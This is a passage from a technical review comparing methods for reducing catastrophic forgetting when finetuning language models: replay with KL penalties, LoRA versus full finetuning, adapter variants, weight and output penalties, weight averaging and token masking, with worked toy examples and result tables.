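In practice, KL gives a steadier signal because it compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens instead of rewarding only the sampled one.

A 205-million-parameter model finetuned on mathematics forgot least with the KL penalty, and text the model had generated itself reduced forgetting as much as real pretraining data did. The researchers then finetuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. When prompted with only the token that marks the start of a document, Llama generated text much like pretraining data, including a piece about Cinderella and the start of a Python program. A KL penalty on this text almost eliminated forgetting on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests.

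A KL penalty on the pretraining data of OLMo 3, a different open model, worked equally well. But next-token training on the same data caused more forgetting than no replay. The researchers suggest that this training made Llama learn a new kind of text, whereas the KL penalty only kept its predictions close to the original ones.

Developers can also combine real and self-generated data. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built on Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, whose post-training data are public. The new model's finetuning mixture included some of those data, along with answers and reasoning generated by the unmodified Nemotron. In the on-policy replay experiments, a model's own answers protected its performance on earlier finetuning tasks well only if those answers were good.

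Replay cannot help much if the model has no spare capacity. *Forgetting in Language Models* cites estimates that a transformer stores roughly 2 to 4 bits per parameter, which would limit a 6-million-parameter model to 1.5 to 3 megabytes. The researchers trained a model of that size on 17,000 tokens of text per parameter and then finetuned it on Spanish. Whenever its Spanish improved, its English got worse, and the strength of the KL penalty only changed the balance between the two. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

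ULME training turned the smallest Qwen3 model into an embedding model with almost no change on MMLU or GSM8K, even though the model had already been trained on about 60,000 tokens per parameter. The number of training tokens alone therefore doesn't show how much capacity a model has left, perhaps because new tasks differ in how much they require a model to store.

Replay also makes high learning rates safer. Without it, the small English models had to learn Spanish at a low learning rate to preserve their English, and a rate ten times lower needed about ten times as many steps. With replay, they could learn quickly without much forgetting. This is the best evidence that replay improves the trade-off between learning and forgetting, because the researchers varied the learning rate both with and without replay. But nearly all of this evidence comes from models with at most 46 million parameters,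 and the Llama experiment didn't test written answers.

### LoRA against full finetuning

LoRA restricts finetuning to a low-rank correction to the weights, which might stop a model from changing too much. In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared LoRA with full finetuning, and most later work responds to this comparison. They trained Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics, using either up to 20 billion tokens of raw text or smaller sets of questions and answers. They searched for the best learning rate for each method and tried LoRA ranks of 16, 64 and 256. They measured retention as the average score on three multiple-choice tests, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge.

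The new-task column in the table gives the best score on HumanEval for code and on GSM8K for mathematics. The retention scores come mostly from the end of training, so the two columns don't always come from the same saved model.

| Training data | New task, full / LoRA | Retention, full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3 / 22.4 | 54.5 / 61.7 |
| Code, questions and answers | 49.7 / 49.8 | 41.4 / 50.9 |
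| Mathematics, raw text | 29.3 / 20.3 | 61.3 / 61.6 |
| Mathematics, questions and answers | 64.2 / 63.4 | 55.9 / 56.7 |

The LoRA score of 50.9 is for rank 64, and the others are for rank 256. Lower ranks generally learned less and forgot less, so choosing a rank mostly means choosing how much learning to give up for less forgetting. When Biderman and colleagues plotted learning against forgetting, LoRA had the better trade-off for code, and full finetuning had the better one for mathematics. On code questions, LoRA with rank 256 also learned as much as full finetuning with weight decay or dropout, two standard ways to limit overfitting, and forgot less.

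These frontiers cover different training lengths, but each method used only the learning rate that was best for the new task. The GPT-2 experiments in *Optimizer-Model Consistency* already showed the drawback of that choice. When the researchers plotted many learning rates for Llama 2 7B on the same mathematics questions, full finetuning again had a better frontier than LoRA.

This doesn't settle the question for code, because mathematics was already the subject on which full finetuning did better in the 2024 experiments. The later study found that full finetuning also did better on code, but only in GPT-2. It also found that forgetting was lowest when finetuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, so the optimizer could affect comparisons with LoRA.

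Other results show that the comparison depends on the learning rate and the measure. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) found that LoRA forgot less than full finetuning even when both fitted the new task equally well, but forgot more at large learning rates. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained BERT, an older model, on several language tasks in a row. Average forgetting of the earlier tasks was 0.6% with LoRA and 19.9% with full finetuning. Yet full finetuning ended with the higher average accuracy over all the tasks, 64.5% against 59.5%, so it would be the better choice for someone who needs all of them.

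### Newer adapters

Researchers have proposed dozens of variants of LoRA. DoRA learns the size of each row of a weight matrix separately from its direction. PiSSA starts its correction from the largest patterns in the original matrix, and OFT multiplies the matrix by a rotation instead of adding a correction. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that LoRA and its variants reached about the same new-task score once each had a suitable learning rate. One variant needed a rate more than ten times lower than LoRA's, so comparing the methods at a single rate would be misleading.

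Their retention differs more. In *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, Li, Lu and Liu (2026) tuned the learning rate for each of six adapter methods and trained every selected setting three times. The table shows results for four of the methods when Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 20,000 coding examples. The first two columns give scores on stricter versions of HumanEval and MBPP, and the last gives the rise in loss on Wikipedia text.

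| Method | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 50.8 | 0 |
| LoRA | 37.0 | 54.8 | 0.011 |
| DoRA | 37.8 | 56.1 | 0.014 |
| OFT | 39.0 | 54.4 | 0.025 |
| PiSSA | 40.5 | 53.9 | 0.043 |

PiSSA learned the most on one test and the least on the other, and its loss on general text rose four times as much as LoRA's. That rise of 0.043 increases perplexity by only about 4%. Across both models and both subjects, LoRA forgot least in six of eight comparisons. DoRA usually forgot slightly more than LoRA but scored higher in all four coding comparisons.

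Li and colleagues also tried to undo the forgetting by restoring the largest patterns in the original matrices. For every method, this reduced the rise in general-text loss more than restoring smaller patterns did. With LoRA, the repair lowered mathematics accuracy by about 1 point on Qwen2.5 7B but by 27 points on Llama. On Llama, much of the new skill evidently depended on the same patterns as the old abilities, so the two were hard to separate.

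None of these runs used full finetuning, so they can't show whether adapters as a group improve the frontier. LoRA's clearest advantage is lower memory use, because it trains under 1% of the weights at common ranks. But Biderman and colleagues found that it tended to train more slowly than full finetuning at the same batch size.

### Penalties on moving the weights

A penalty adds a cost for every step away from the original model. A model with a single weight *w* shows what this does. The weight starts at 0, and the new task would be best served by moving it to 1. Let the new-task loss be k(w − 1)²/2 and the penalty pw²/2. The total is lowest where its slope is zero:

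k(w − 1) + pw = 0, so w = k/(k + p)

With k = 1, the weight reaches 0.8 under a weak penalty (p = 0.25) and 0.2 under a strong one (p = 4).

Suppose the loss on old tasks is w²/2 and the loss on the new task is (1 − w)²/2. Without a penalty, finetuning moves w from 0 to 1, so the new-task loss falls from 0.5 to 0 and the old-task loss rises from 0 to 0.5. If a penalty stops w at 0.8, the model gets 96% of that gain and 64% of the damage. If a stronger penalty stops w at 0.2, it gets 36% of the gain and 4% of the damage. The penalty therefore only determines where the model lands on the trade-off curve, but a weak penalty can avoid 36% of the damage while giving up 4% of the gain.

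With more than one weight, a penalty can do better by treating the weights differently. This is the idea of elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017. It adds

(λ/2) Σ_i F_i (w_i − w_i,base)²

where F_i estimates how much the old tasks depend on weight *i*. The usual estimate is the average squared slope of the model's log-probabilities with respect to that weight, measured on old data.

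Suppose a new task pulls two weights equally from 0 towards 1, and old tasks depend only on the second weight. A penalty of 4 on both weights leaves each at 0.2, and the model gets 36% of the possible gain on the new task. With a penalty of 0 on the first weight and 4 on the second, the weights end at 1 and 0.2, and the model gets 68% of the gain with the same damage to old tasks. The frontier moves because the penalty no longer restricts a weight that old tasks don't need.

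Real networks are more complicated, because the effect of one weight depends on others and the importance estimates need data that represent the old abilities. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) applies a similar penalty to LoRA's weights, which reduced forgetting by roughly 4 percentage points compared with plain LoRA. More varied old data gave better protection, but stronger penalties still led to less or slower learning.

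### Penalties on changing the outputs

A penalty can also apply to changes in the model's predictions rather than its weights. The KL penalty in *Forgetting in Language Models* does this on old kinds of text. Applying the penalty to the new training examples is easier but riskier, because the model is supposed to change its behavior on those.

*Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding λ times the KL divergence to ordinary supervised finetuning (SFT) is equivalent to training towards a blend of the demonstrated token, weighted 1/(1 + λ), and the original model's predictions, weighted λ/(1 + λ). The demonstration's weight is k/(k + p), as in the one-weight case, with k = 1 and p = λ. If the original model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.1, the target probability for that token is 0.82 when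 λ = 0.25 and 0.28 when λ = 4.

Two 4-billion-parameter models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, were trained on records of an AI agent repairing software. The new task was SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, and a problem counted as solved if any of three attempts worked. The other columns test science questions, tool use and programming. Each cell gives the number solved by Qwen3.5-4B, then by Qwen3-4B-Thinking.

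| Training | SWE-bench Lite (of 89) | GPQA (of 198) | Tool use (of 200) | LiveCodeBench (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 / 18 | 151 / 131 | 111 / 102 | 60 / 92 |
| SFT | 59 / 31 | 133 / 127 | 100 / 48 | 48 / 82 |
| SFT with KL penalty | 57 / 16 | 130 / 133 | 105 / 83 | 44 / 87 |
| Small-step SFT | 53 / 12 | 142 / 125 | 112 / 108 | 63 / 88 |
| PG-SFT | 59 / 27 | 150 / 131 | 111 / 110 | 61 / 85 |

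On Qwen3.5, the KL penalty cut the drift in the model's predictions by about 40% but didn't reliably preserve the other abilities. On Qwen3, it recovered much of the lost tool use, but the model ended up worse at repairing software than before training. Small-step SFT, which limits how far each update can raise a token's probability, kept both models closest to their originals, but neither learned the new task.

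PG-SFT, the researchers' own method, varies the strength of the penalty between the agent's turns. The original model scores each turn twice, once normally and once with a hint about the action it leads to. If the hint raises a token's probability from 0.4 to 0.7, it closes half of the gap to 1, so the demonstration gets a weight of one half. A turn that remains improbable with the hint gets little weight, on the assumption that much of it is style.

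On Qwen3, this method kept nine of the 13 extra repairs and avoided the collapse in tool use. A control run on Qwen3.5 applied the average penalty strength, 0.35, to every token instead of varying it. The control stayed about as close to the original model as PG-SFT did, but solved 50 software problems compared with PG-SFT's 59. It did better on LiveCodeBench, where it solved 72 problems and PG-SFT solved 61.

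Differences of five or ten problems on one run are weak evidence, and the comparison reports the uniform penalty at only two strengths. The results do show that a small overall drift does not guarantee retention. PG-SFT also takes more compute than SFT because the original model has to process the training data too.

### Averaging the original and finetuned weights

Weight averaging needs no further training. It takes the original and finetuned versions of each weight and sets

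w = (1 − a) w_base + a w_tuned

For a LoRA model, this means multiplying the correction BA by *a*. In the one-weight example, the two versions are 0 and 1, so the average is *a*. Choosing *a* = k/(k + p) gives the same result as the penalty. With averaging, an experimenter can try many values of *a* on a finished model instead of repeating the training for each penalty strength.

Halfway between the original and finetuned models, at a = 0.5, the new-task and old-task losses are both 0.125. Their total is 0.25, compared with 0.5 for either model. The average keeps three quarters of the gain and avoids three quarters of the damage because each loss rises slowly near its minimum and faster farther away. An average can also do better than both models on the new task alone. If finetuning has overfitted and the best weight for unseen examples is 0.7, stopping at 0.7 is better than going to 1.

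Weight averaging works only if the losses keep a bowl-like shape between the two sets of weights. One of Harmon and colleagues' merges may have failed because this condition wasn't met. The CapTrack merges retained more general capability only by giving up gains in law.

A single value of *a* also treats all weights alike. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Guided Mixing for MLLM Adaptation*, calculate a separate value for each weight. Let h_new and h_old be the curvatures of the new-task and old-task losses, which measure how fast each loss rises as that weight moves away from its best value. The best share of the finetuned weight is then

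a_i = h_new / (h_new + αh_old)

where α sets the importance of old abilities. With α = 1, a weight with curvatures of 4 for the new task and 1 for old tasks takes 80% of its finetuned value. If the curvatures are the other way round, it takes 20%. This is again the k/(k + p) rule, applied to each weight after training.

Yang and colleagues also describe a version that resets some weights to their values from before finetuning instead of blending them. It resets the weights with the lowest values of (h_new − αh_old) × (w_base − w_tuned)²/2, which are important for old tasks but not for the new one. On two image-and-text models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL, both versions balanced new and old abilities better than earlier merging methods.

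The method needs a sample of old tasks to estimate the curvatures, so it is less convenient than plain averaging. The formula also assumes that weights act independently and that each model is at a minimum of its own loss. Finetuned models often haven't reached a minimum, because developers stop training early to avoid overfitting.

### Choosing what to train on

Another approach leaves out the training text that does the most harm. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) skip the loss on any token to which the original model gives a probability below 0.4 (a perplexity above 2.5). This excludes 20% to 24% of the tokens, though the model still reads them as context. TALR is similar but only reduces the weight of such tokens.

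The table compares this masking with ordinary LoRA finetuning and with two ways of rewriting the answers. In one, the model writes up to 32 answers to each question, and the researchers keep correct ones. In the other, the model rephrases the reference answer. Each cell gives the relative change on the new task, then the average relative change on other tests, in percent.

| Model and new task | Reference answers | Own answers | Rephrased answers | Masked reference answers |
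|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, MBPP | −21.8 / −38.2 | 5.7 / −8.1 | −4.7 / −3.2 | 0.0 / 0.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, MATH | −22.8 / −36.7 | 9.1 / −1.7 | −28.8 / −14.1 | 7.8 / −2.9 |
| Llama 3 8B, MBPP | −2.2 / −34.7 | 1.6 / 3.1 | −9.6 / −5.3 | 3.2 / −0.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, MATH | −17.8 / −14.1 | 9.6 / 0.3 | 4.8 / −1.1 | 6.4 / −0.3 |

Masking preserved the other abilities about as well as using the model's own answers did. It took less than ten minutes of computation on a graphics processor before training, while generating and checking the answers took between 12 hours and more than two days.

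But in all four cases, ordinary finetuning made the model worse at the task it was training on. That baseline is far from the frontier, so these results don't show that masking beats well-tuned finetuning. Masking also produced no measurable gain for Gemma on MBPP. It should work worst when the improbable tokens are what the model needs to learn, as with the invented authors' names that models had trouble learning with TALR.

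Other methods drop whole examples. *Learn More, Forget Less* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first trains on all the data for one pass and records the size of each example's gradient. It then keeps only the examples whose gradients are close to the most common sizes. A very small gradient suggests that the model has already learned the material, and a very large one suggests that the example is confusing or wrong.

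For Qwen1.5-7B on Chinese medical questions, training on the selected half of the data scored 5.4 on BLEU, a measure of word overlap with the reference answers, compared with 3.5 for a random half and 3.8 for the full set. Liu and colleagues also report much less forgetting of general abilities. But word overlap is a weak measure of whether medical advice is correct, and smaller datasets may reduce forgetting just by shortening the training. Because the method begins with a full pass through the data, it saves time only if the main training makes several passes.

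### Whether the baselines were tuned

Replay, variable penalties and token masking all have results that seem to beat the whole frontier of ordinary finetuning, which would be impossible if retaining general capability always meant gaining less on the new objective. However, a poorly tuned baseline would make any method look as though it had avoided the trade-off.

| Work | How the researchers set the learning rate |
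|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | Searched for each method, then kept the best for the new task |
| *Optimizer-Model Consistency* | Plotted a range of rates for each method |
| *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* | Tuned for each adapter, without full finetuning |
| *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* | One rule for all runs, checked on one model and kind of text |
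| *Forgetting in Language Models* | Varied for Spanish, one low rate for mathematics |
| Kotha and Liang | Tuned for small models, taken from another paper for web navigation |

*Forgetting in Language Models* found, surprisingly, that LoRA learned less and forgot more than full finetuning on mathematics. This is probably because it used the same low learning rate, 0.00001, for every method. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those for full finetuning.

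Papers that introduce adapter methods often omit details needed to judge their comparisons. Li, Lu and Liu examined 64 such papers that compared their method with a baseline. Only seven clearly documented using separate validation data to choose from at least three learning rates for both the new method and the baseline, and only nine reported how much results varied between repeated training runs of both. Most of the other papers were unclear on these points, so readers can't tell whether their baselines were well tuned.

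In the one-weight example, the trade-off is unavoidable because both tasks compete for the same weight. With two weights, part of the gain on the new task came without any loss on the old one. The Spanish experiments showed the same difference in actual language models. A model with no spare capacity could not learn Spanish without losing English, but a model with spare capacity could. Whether replay still beats a carefully chosen low learning rate remains to be tested in models with 7 billion or more parameters, on tests that require written answers.
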